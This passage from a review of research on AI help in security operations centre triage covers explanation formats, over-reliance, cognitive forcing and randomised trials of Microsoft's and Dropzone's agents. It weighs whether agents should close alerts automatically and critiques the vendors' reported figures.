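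How often analysts could explain a verdict depended heavily on the case. In one case, the organisation's own vulnerability scanner set off 15 alerts. All 12 analysts called it a false alarm, and eight could explain why, because the database of machines identified the scanner. In another, developers' machines set off alerts by connecting to outside addresses, which a firewall rule explicitly allowed. Eleven analysts got the verdict right, but only one gave an acceptable reason, "developer test". Another wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to an operating system. That may well describe the traffic, but it didn't justify closing the alert, because this SOC normally investigates such downloads in case they hide malicious activity.

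The paper contradicts itself about the fourth case, in which a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming traffic across several servers, kept contacting a Microsoft address that Windows computers use to check whether they are online. The main text and tables call this a false positive, but a footnote calls it "a true alarm" because the traffic, though legitimate in general, should never have come from this machine.

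If the footnote is correct, the nine analysts whom the paper counts as right on this case were wrong, and the other three were right. The total then falls from 60 right verdicts to 54, or 75%. The two statements may reflect different meanings of "false alarm", since there was apparently no attack but there was something to fix. Analysts who use the term differently would also give a model conflicting labels.

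### Using analysts' reasons as corrections

If a system turned the wrong reason in the Ubuntu answer into a rule, that rule could close alerts about such downloads anywhere on the network, including the ones that this SOC wants to investigate. A rule based on the correct reason would apply only to traffic that the developers' firewall rule allows.

Some failed explanations would do less damage than this. The researchers wanted explanations that showed an understanding of the cause or would help another analyst, so they rejected answers such as "everything is normal", which a system couldn't turn into much of a rule anyway. The analysts also had only five minutes per case and may have understood more than they wrote. The ratings were partly subjective too. The three reviewers initially agreed on 82% of them, and one reviewer thought "developer test" was too vague.

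One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several good ones. A centre therefore can't rule out weak explanations by accepting reasons only from experienced or confident staff. The three best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the database of machines. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database.

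This suggests that a correction form should ask for evidence as well as a reason. The form could require the analyst to select the firewall rule or database entry that makes the activity legitimate, and the software could check that the rule or entry applies to the alert before storing the correction. This would take longer than typing a two-word reason, so it makes most sense for corrections that will affect many later alerts.

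### Four explanation formats

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security classified simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives.

Each participant used all four formats: a confidence display, a written rationale of two or three sentences, a counterfactual explanation with sliders for changing the inputs, and a confidence display with an optional rationale. Participants rated their own workload from 0 to 100 on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire.

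| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Confidence and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| "Trust calibration" | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

Confidence with an optional rationale looks like the best choice. It took less time and effort than the counterfactual format and was more accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The written rationale alone was fastest, but Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. That makes the paper's recommendation of written rationales as the main format for junior analysts seem risky.

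Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any format was better than a recommendation alone or no AI at all. Each person also judged only four alerts per format. The gap between 65% and 82% is therefore about two-thirds of an alert per person, and one unusually easy or hard alert could noticeably affect it.

Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was wrong. If it was right 90% of the time, participants would have done better to accept every recommendation, even with the best format, but if it was right 60% of the time, they corrected many of its mistakes. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to include wrong recommendations and count how many of them participants accept, as *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) did with 167 analysts.

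The name of the "trust calibration" score is misleading. The score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation, rescaled to 0–100. Calibrated trust would be high when the AI is right and low when it is wrong, but a participant who completely trusted every wrong recommendation could still get a high score. The results therefore show that people trusted the AI most with the combined format, which is good only if its recommendations were reliable.

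### ContextBuddy and the value of showing less

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that helps analysts with an earlier step, deciding which facts to look at. The assistant learns from past investigations which kinds of information, such as packet counts or traffic content, analysts requested for each sort of alert, and suggests the same kinds for new alerts.

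The researchers had no suitable records of real investigations, so they trained software agents to stand in for analysts. The agents requested information about events in two public datasets, HIKARI-2021 and UNSW-NB15, and then classified the events. ContextBuddy learned to imitate these requests and suggested extra information when the agents worked on new events. An agent changed its verdict only if the extra information raised its confidence.

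With this help, the agents' F1 scores rose by 2.5% on HIKARI-2021 and 9% on UNSW-NB15. Only about 15 verdicts changed from right to wrong. But the simulation included no agents that received randomly chosen extra information, so some of the gain may have come from having more information, regardless of how it was chosen.

The second experiment used 13 people, only one of whom had ever worked with an intrusion detection system. It had three conditions:

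- **Unassisted:** participants saw all the facts about an alert.
- **One-time:** they saw only the facts that ContextBuddy had selected.
- **Iterative:** they started with ContextBuddy's selection but could change it.

The "unassisted" participants still got some help from AI, because the screen in every condition displayed SHAP explanations with evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending a verdict. Participants could also compare the alert with statistics from past data. Each person judged four alerts per condition, for a total of 52 verdicts.

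| | Unassisted | One-time | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Mental effort | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.88 |

One-time help raised accuracy by 21.1 percentage points, from 34 correct verdicts to 45, and cut the time taken by 24%. Seven of the 11 additional correct verdicts were on one kind of alert, harmless activity that the system tended to misclassify as an attack. No unassisted participant judged that alert correctly, but seven of the 13 did with one-time help.

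This result is promising for beginners, who may not know which of several dozen measurements matter. The same design could serve experienced analysts less well, because the selection might leave out a fact that only they would recognise as important. We can't tell from the simulation whether this happens, because ContextBuddy gave the simulated agents more information, while in the human experiment it mostly removed information.

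Singh and colleagues predicted that participants would trust ContextBuddy more if they could check and adjust its selection, but trust did not increase. It was 4.94 in this iterative condition, about the same as with one-time help and slightly lower than in the unassisted condition. Accuracy fell back to the unassisted level. Participants said the option felt like having two versions of ContextBuddy, and they didn't know which to follow when the two disagreed.

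But the iterative condition always came last, and everyone judged the same four alerts in it, so tiredness or harder alerts could explain part of the drop. Professional analysts have asked for more control over explanations, and they might use it better than these beginners did. Still, the study does not support the idea that control alone creates trust. Trust was also slightly higher in the unassisted condition than with one-time help, even though participants made far more mistakes unassisted. A centre that chose between these two designs by asking users which they trusted could therefore choose the worse one.

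### When checking is easier than solving

Experiments outside security help show why explanations only sometimes reduce over-reliance. The results conflict, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, but differences in how much work it takes to check an answer may explain much of the conflict.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

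The highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest mazes, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Checking whether a highlighted line crossed a wall took much less effort than solving such a large maze alone. A written route ("left, up, right") contained the same information but was tedious to follow, and it didn't reduce over-reliance. When the software coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people tried that version.

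Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In a simple version of that calculation, checking is worthwhile when

chance that the AI is wrong × cost of accepting an error > cost of checking

If a triage agent is wrong on 5% of alerts and a check takes five minutes, checking is worthwhile only if an error would be as bad for the analyst as losing more than 100 minutes. If the check takes one minute, the threshold falls to 20 minutes. Whether analysts check depends on how much an error matters to them. In another of the maze studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. A SOC that rewards analysts only for closing alerts quickly probably encourages them to accept the agent's verdicts.

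*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) also argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. By that standard, the "new country" line in the failed-login alert gives an analyst little help, even if it is faithful to the model. A link to the record that lists the address as the company's VPN exit would let them check the important fact in seconds.

Some direct evidence supports preferring links over explanations. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) highlights a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or when a wrong explanation contained a visible inconsistency.

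The maze studies are still a best case for explanations, because the AI's mistakes always included a line crossing a wall, which anyone can see. But a triage agent can cite genuine log lines and miss the one that matters, and the analyst may have to phone the employee to find out whether a login was theirs. Fok argues that in most tasks, no explanation makes the AI's answer easy to verify, and this is probably true of many alerts.

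### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Otherwise, that answer can act as an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far enough from. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants' final estimates were on average about halfway between their own independent estimates and the AI's. They moved towards the AI whether or not this made their estimates more accurate.

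*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt this process. Depending on the design, people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The advice came from a simulated AI and was wrong a quarter of the time.

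| Correct choice of ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut the share of people who accepted its answer from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies people in the forcing designs made slightly worse choices when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay. People tended to prefer and trust the AI more in the designs where they caught fewer of its errors.

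*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar trade-off among specialists. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, and others first recorded their own. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing its advice. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists on average, so deciding first also had a drawback.

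Whether deciding first is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. The meal experiment suggests that making people decide first raised their accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, deciding first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, and the break-even point for security alerts could be very different. Missed attacks usually do more harm than false alarms, so deciding first can be justified even if overall accuracy falls slightly.

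Cognitive forcing doesn't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that forcing can reduce over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance.

Deciding first did not take the radiologists longer, but they would have examined every X-ray anyway. An analyst who would otherwise accept an agent's verdict after a quick look would, by deciding first, lose much of the time the agent saves. A SOC could reserve the method for a random sample of alerts and for decisions that are hard to undo, such as shutting down a server.

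### Evidence without a recommendation

Most of the designs so far start from the AI's answer and try to make people examine it. In a hypothesis-driven design, the analyst picks a possible explanation, such as "someone is guessing passwords" or "a script has an old password", and the system shows the evidence for and against it without giving an answer of its own.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system around the weight of evidence, which for a hypothesis h and a fact x is

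weight = log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. With natural logarithms, a weight of 2.0 means the fact is about 7.4 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Forty failed logins might have that weight for password guessing and just as high a weight for a broken script, in which case the analyst would see that this evidence can't distinguish between the two.

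Le and colleagues tested the design on members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Participants who saw the evidence for all three price levels made more accurate decisions and over-relied on the AI less than those who saw its recommendation and the evidence for it. They were also slightly more likely to go against the AI's prediction when it was right. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that another test of evidence without recommendations found no significant improvement, and that participants engaged little with the evidence.

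*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that people who get an AI recommendation and people who explore the evidence without one can be equally accurate but make different kinds of errors. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further help, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation.

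Benk and Miller measured two things. Sensitivity, d′, is how well people tell the two kinds of cases apart, and the criterion, c, is how much evidence they need before they answer "yes":

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is the share of real themes people accept, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower c means people answer "yes" on weaker evidence.

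Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The value of c was 0.19 lower for people who got a recommendation than for people who had no AI, and 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group did not differ significantly from people without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation.

A 0.34 drop in c would matter in a SOC. Suppose an analyst escalates 80% of real attacks and 20% of harmless alerts. If d′ stays the same, the drop would raise those shares to about 88% and 31%. In a queue of 10 attacks and 90 harmless alerts, the analyst would catch about one more attack and escalate about ten more false alarms. That would be an improvement if missing an attack does more harm than ten false alarms, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias".

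A triage agent that calls most alerts benign might shift analysts the other way, so that they demand more evidence before they call anything an attack. The word puzzles don't test this. A SOC could test it by adding old alerts with known answers to the queue, hiding the agent's verdict on half of them, and comparing analysts' c with and without the verdict.

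## Randomised trials of AI help in triage

A Microsoft trial with professional analysts gives the best evidence so far on whether an agent's benign verdicts make analysts less willing to call anything an attack. A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a difference between them too large to be luck is evidence that the tool caused it.

The other trials with security staff tested an agent from Dropzone AI and Microsoft's earlier assistant, Security Copilot. In every case, the company that sells the tool ran or supported the trial.

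### The phishing trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, James Bono of Microsoft tested an early version of the company's triage agent on 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Expert graders had found 11 of the 93 to be malicious. For each email, the analyst got a folder of screenshots, links and text, chose "malicious" or "not malicious", and could not go back.

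Chance assigned the analysts to three groups:

- **Control (52 people):** the emails came in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Blind (59 people):** the emails that the agent had called malicious came first, but the analysts didn't know this and saw no verdicts.
- **Aware (56 people):** the order was the same as for the Blind group, and the analysts also got the agent's verdicts, its written rationales and a note on its accuracy.

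The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, which left no errors for analysts to catch, so Bono planted some by reversing correct verdicts and attaching plausible rationales. For example, he gave a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365 the rationale from a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Each queue had five malicious emails, one of which the agent called benign, and 20 harmless ones, one of which it called malicious. This gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. The note to the Aware group stated that about 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of benign verdicts were correct.

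Analysts who made an honest effort earned $35 to $85, depending on speed and accuracy. A correct answer on a malicious email counted four times as much as one on a harmless email. Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40%.

The Aware group got the verdicts, rationales and accuracy note together, so the trial can't show whether the rationales added anything to the verdicts. Testing this would require a fourth group with the verdicts and the note but no rationales. The verdict appeared on the main screen, while the rationale was in a separate text file, and the paper doesn't report how many analysts opened the file.

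### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

The trial's best-known result is that the Aware group found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group. Bono calculated this figure for the resolve-benign protocol, which nobody in the trial followed. Every analyst judged all 25 emails, and Bono then compared the Aware group's work on only the emails the agent had labelled malicious with the Control group's work on all 25.

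Most of the gain comes from how rare malicious emails are. Only 11 in 93 emails are malicious, so a Control analyst has to open about 8.5 emails to find each one, while an analyst with an error-free agent opens only one. The Aware group also recognised slightly more of the malicious emails, 88% against 79%, which multiplies the gain by 1.1. But they spent longer on each flagged email, which multiplies the gain by about 0.7, judging by the published result. Multiplying 8.5, 1.1 and 0.7 gives a total gain of about 6.5.

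The gain shrinks if the agent makes mistakes or malicious emails are more common. Bono used the Blind group to estimate how much of it comes from the shorter queue and how much from the verdicts, rationales and accuracy note:

| Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails | Gain per minute | Due to shorter queue | Due to verdicts, rationales and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 6.5 times | 83% | 17% |
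| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times | 78% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% | 13% |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% | 17% |

Bono sometimes attributes the larger share to "prioritization", but sorting a queue saves time only if analysts stop before the end. The Aware group took 50.5 minutes to judge all 25 emails and the Control group took 56.9, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper's table labels its times in seconds, but nobody investigates 25 emails in 57 seconds, and the totals fit minutes.)

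The paper's 77% improvement in accuracy also needs careful interpretation because it compares F1 scores under the protocol with an error-free agent, where the Control group scored 0.53 and the Aware group 0.93. Every email in the Aware group's queue was malicious under that protocol, so false positives were impossible. The agent alone would have scored 1.0, and the analysts lowered the score by rejecting 12% of its correct verdicts. With the planted errors included, the agent alone would score 0.80, while the analysts scored 0.77 because they rejected some real attacks as well as nearly half of the agent's false alarms.

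With an 80% accurate agent, recall was 70% under the protocol and 79% in the Control group. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates the drop at 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that the productivity gains come without any loss of protection. The trial is too small to support that conclusion. Its p-value of 0.497 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 16 points worse to 8 points better, which is wider than the paper's example of an acceptable change, 3 points either way.

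Microsoft has simplified the result further in its marketing. In a blog post about its Security Copilot agents, Microsoft (2026) calls the trials "independent", although a Microsoft employee wrote the paper. In another post, Microsoft (2026) claims that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". That figure holds only per minute of analysts' time. The Control group found 79% of the malicious emails, so 6.5 times as many would be more than the total.

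### Malicious and benign verdicts

The trial's two main findings on behaviour point in opposite directions. The table shows how often analysts' answers matched the agent's verdicts. The Control group never saw the verdicts, so its match rate is a baseline.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group matched it | Control group matched it |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
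| "Benign", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Benign", wrong | 46% | 17% |

On emails that the agent called malicious, the two groups did not differ significantly, and Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping these verdicts. That is reasonable, but each analyst saw only one wrong malicious verdict, so the trial could easily have missed a real 20-point increase in how often they accepted such errors.

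Bono also points out that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails, but the order of the emails weakens this as evidence of careful checking. Four of the five malicious emails were among the first five that the Aware group opened, when people were still learning the task, while the Control group saw them at random points. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group but no verdicts, so its times could show how much of the difference comes from the order, but the paper doesn't report them.

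Among emails that the agent called benign, the Aware group missed 46% of the malicious ones, compared with 17% for the Control group. The percentages for these emails give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3 for the Control group and 1.2 for the Aware group, so both could tell malicious emails from harmless ones about equally well. Benk and Miller's other measure, the criterion (c), was about −0.3 for the Control group and 0.5 for the Aware group, which means that the Aware group wanted much more evidence before calling an email malicious. The order of the emails may also explain part of this difference, since almost everything after the first five was harmless.

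Following the agent was reasonable, given what the analysts knew. Under the trial's scoring, accepting all 20 benign verdicts would have earned 19 points. The Aware group averaged about 18.5 on those emails and the Control group about 15.7. Whether the Aware group relied on the agent too much depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. In many organisations, a missed attack is more than four times as bad.

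Bono takes the 46% as a reason to adopt the resolve-benign protocol, arguing that showing analysts the email wastes their time if they will mostly agree with a benign verdict anyway. But the Control group caught 83% of the same attacks, so the result supports showing analysts the email without the verdict at least as well as it supports closing the alert.

### One thousand reported emails

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent has a precision and recall of 80%. It flags 120 emails, of which 96 are malicious, and calls the other 880 benign, including 24 that are malicious. The trial's rates then give the following results:

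| Workflow | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, analysts review everything | 99 | 21 | 311 | 39 |
| Agent closes what it calls benign | 84 | 36 | 13 | 5 |
| Analysts also review the 880, verdicts shown | 97 | 23 | 133 | 32 |
| Analysts also review the 880, verdicts hidden | 104 | 16 | 313 | 40 |

Automatic closure removes about 96% of the false alarms and 87% of the work. It also leaves 36 attacks undetected, because the agent closes 24 and analysts dismiss about 12 that it flags. That is 15 more than analysts miss without the agent, or about five more with Bono's adjustment for experience.

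When analysts review the 880 emails with the verdicts shown, they catch 13 of the 24 attacks, spend 27 hours and raise 120 false alarms. With the verdicts hidden, they catch 20 attacks, but spend 35 hours and raise 300 false alarms. Hidden-verdict review therefore takes nearly two hours and raises 15 false alarms for each attack found. A company might accept that to catch an email that leads to ransomware, but not one that leads to a fake gift-card shop.

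Real errors would probably be harder to catch than the planted ones, because Bono made those from emails that the agent had judged correctly. An email that fools the agent may well fool a person too, so 20 out of 24 is probably too high for real errors.

The hours could be far too low, because the trial's analysts had the evidence ready in a folder and took about two minutes per email. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* reports Microsoft's estimate that reviewing a harmless email can take up to 30 minutes. At 30 minutes each, the 880 emails would take 440 hours to review, or about 22 hours for each attack caught.

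### The case for automatic closure

The best reason to close alerts automatically is that analysts' time is scarce. In the example, analysts find about 16 attacks per hour in flagged emails, but only about one every two hours in the rest, with verdicts shown. A team of two to ten people would have to take that time from other alerts, which may contain more serious attacks. Microsoft says more than 90% of reported emails are harmless in most organisations. It also says its agent saves analysts at the St. Luke's hospital network more than 200 hours a month.

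Analysts can also dismiss real attacks that the software has correctly flagged. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this effect, assuming that analysts catch 90% of the attacks they review. When they review all alerts instead of very few, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls, from 97% to 89%. The model's accuracies are assumed, but analysts in the phishing trial similarly rejected 12% of correct malicious verdicts.

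Another argument is that attackers move too quickly for people to check everything. Microsoft's stated goal is a SOC that "operates at machine speed". In the Illinois break-in, the attacker downloaded files two minutes after getting into the server. An analyst needs 39 hours to check 1,000 emails, so if they are checked in random order, a malicious email waits about 20 working hours on average. An analyst who starts with the flagged emails can finish those in a day.

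However, this argument supports sorting the queue so that analysts open the flagged emails first and the others later. Closing the others doesn't stop any attacker sooner, and if one of them is malicious, nobody responds to it. Attacker speed better justifies automating the response to a malicious verdict, for instance by locking an account. If the verdict is wrong, the response disrupts someone's work, but that person will probably complain, and then the SOC can correct the mistake.

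The most important argument in the long run may be that agents are improving. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested agents on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of them related to the attack. The agents had to search a working SIEM platform for evidence. Five common designs, all using the older GPT-4.1 model, each dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

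Tsegai and colleagues then used the same model to build a system called AIDA. One agent plans the investigation and gives a verdict, and a second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning. A third decides between them. It closes an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation was thorough enough, so an empty search result is not sufficient. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, barely more than the 18.0% that were attacks.

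These results may not fully apply to other attacks. Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying how the other agents had failed on the same alerts, and two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. But if an email agent reached the same recall, it would miss about 4 of the 120 malicious emails instead of 24. Analysts who reviewed the closed emails with verdicts shown would then find about two attacks in 27 hours.

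### The case for checking closed alerts

The main argument for human review is that without it, the agent's missed attacks go unnoticed. Analysts open the emails the agent flags and can correct false alarms, but a malicious email that the agent wrongly closes leaves the same record as a harmless one closed correctly. A centre that never checks closed alerts therefore can't tell what share of attacks its agent misses.

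The misses may also have a common cause. ReAct, one of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, chooses each search based on the last result. It dismissed 30% of attack alerts when at least one search returned records, but 99% when none did. A search can return nothing because nothing happened, because the agent searched the wrong place, or because the logs were missing. An attacker who switches off logging, or an administrator who misconfigures it, could therefore cause such an agent to dismiss a series of related alerts.

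Asking an agent to check its own work does not reliably correct its mistakes. In one design, an agent's review of its own decisions corrected 16 wrong verdicts but reversed 79 correct ones. AIDA did much better with a separate agent as challenger, but all its agents used the same language model and could make the same mistakes. Tsegai and colleagues found 26 attack alerts that all five earlier designs had missed.

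Software can also monitor closed alerts for new evidence. UC Today's *Microsoft Rolls Out New Defender XDR Alert Tuning to Ease SOC Fatigue* (2026) describes a separate Microsoft feature that suppresses certain low-severity alerts, keeps investigating them in the background and reopens them if signs of risk appear. This can help catch attacks that later become obvious, but not those the software never detects.

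The case for checking is stronger outside email. The trial did not test the cloud and identity alerts that Microsoft's agent triages in preview. These include possible reverse shells, which give an attacker remote control of a machine, and accounts that an attacker has taken over by trying common passwords. Wrongly closing one of these alerts could do much more harm, because an attacker may already be inside, whereas a phishing email may not have fooled anyone yet.

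### Blind second review and sampling

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a way to use people's judgement without letting the AI sway it. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The researchers recombined more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos but not security. The method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

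The AI was right in 77% of cases, and the method's advantage came from those. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than showing people the AI's advice. People working alone often made the same mistakes as the AI, so a second person tended to confirm the wrong answer. People in those datasets tended to stick to their first judgement when they saw AI advice, whereas the phishing analysts saw the verdict before they had formed a judgement.

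If two analysts worked at the Control group's rates and their errors were unrelated, the method would catch about 17 of the 24 attacks in the 880 closed emails and raise about 105 false alarms. One analyst who sees the verdicts would catch 13 attacks and raise 120 false alarms. But the method would take about 48 hours instead of 27. Analysts probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second would confirm more of the first one's false alarms than this calculation assumes, and the small advantage in false alarms could disappear.

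Checking a random tenth of the closed emails, again with the verdicts hidden, would take only three and a half hours. Analysts would catch about two of the 24 attacks, so a sample is mainly useful for estimating how many the agent misses. One sample of 88 emails has an 8% chance of containing no attacks, so the centre would have to combine several rounds.

If the agent performs as well as Microsoft's internal figures suggest, the best use of analysts' time on phishing reports seems to be checking a blind sample of the alerts it closes automatically. Centres have no comparable trial for account and cloud alerts, so it would be safer to start with blind review of every closed alert and reduce it only once they have measured how often the agent is wrong.

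### The Dropzone study of 148 analysts

The other recent trial, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), covered investigation rather than first triage. In it, 148 people with varying experience of SOC work or incident response investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to files stored on Amazon's cloud service and the other about failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, says in a press release that it randomly assigned participants to use Dropzone AI's agent or to work manually.

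The AI-assisted group finished the first investigation 45% faster and the second 61% faster. The accuracy results are less clear. According to the press release, the AI-assisted group was 22% more accurate on the first alert and 29% more accurate on the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% with AI assistance against 86% without for the first alert, and 85% against 81% for the second. Those differences are 11 and 4 percentage points, or 13% and 5% in relative terms, and neither pair matches the press release. The two sets of numbers may come from different measures of accuracy, but in both the AI-assisted group was more accurate on each alert.

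The study also reports that the agent protected analysts from fatigue. Scores for completing the key steps of an investigation fell 29% from the first alert to the second in the manual group and 16% in the AI-assisted group. But two investigations are a weak test of fatigue, and the second alert may have been harder to document.

Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. These ratings are not good evidence that the agent did not cause over-reliance, although Virtualization Review takes them as a sign of this. The published results include no wrong answers from the agent, so they can't show whether analysts would have accepted one. The alerts had already passed a first triage, and the stated aim was to study cases where people confirm a malicious finding. The study therefore has little bearing on false positives or on whether an agent can safely close alerts.

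Dropzone AI calls the study "independent". The Cloud Security Alliance says that its own analysts handled the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content. It also says that Dropzone is a corporate member and supported the project. Participants rated their attitude to AI at 8.6 out of 10 before they began, so it is not surprising that 94% of those who used the agent said they liked AI more afterwards.

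### Microsoft's earlier Security Copilot trials

Security Copilot answers questions and writes summaries inside Microsoft's Defender product, and leaves the decisions to the analyst. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials of it, one with 149 novices and one with 147 security professionals. Participants were randomly assigned to use Defender with or without Copilot. They worked on a simulated ransomware attack and an email fraud. They answered questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

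| | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in correct answers with Copilot | 7% | 35% |
| Time saved at equal accuracy | 23% | 26% |
| Key facts in summary, with and without Copilot | 7.0 and 4.7 of 15 | 10.6 and 5.9 of 15 |

Among professionals, the only clear improvement in multiple-choice answers was on questions about scripts. On the response task, those with Copilot were as accurate as the control group but 26% slower. Edelman and colleagues suggest this was because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

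The summary scores are the least convincing result because participants could paste in Copilot's own text, so the scores partly measure Copilot rather than the analyst. A language model counted the key facts in each summary but was not instructed to look for unsupported claims. A summary with ten true facts and three invented ones could therefore have scored very well, even though the invented ones might misdirect an investigation.

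The size of the novices' gain also depends on how the researchers cleaned the data. *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024) puts the novices' gain in accuracy at 44% instead of 35%, and says they were recruited through Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. The 44% may come from an earlier analysis, since the white paper with the 35% figure says that the team had revised its rules for excluding participants. Both figures show a gain, but they differ by nine points for the same trial, so neither should be taken as exact.

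These trials show that an assistant can help people understand an attack they already know is real. Participants never had to decide whether an alert was a false positive. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports similar gains, with 35% better accuracy and 30% less time, but its tasks were fixing login problems and managing devices, which are even less like triage.

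The novices estimated that Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only five minutes longer. That difference understates the real saving, because some of the control group gave up on hard questions. Even so, a centre that wants to know how many hours an agent saves should measure them from its ticket records rather than rely on users' estimates.

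## Studies of working operations centres

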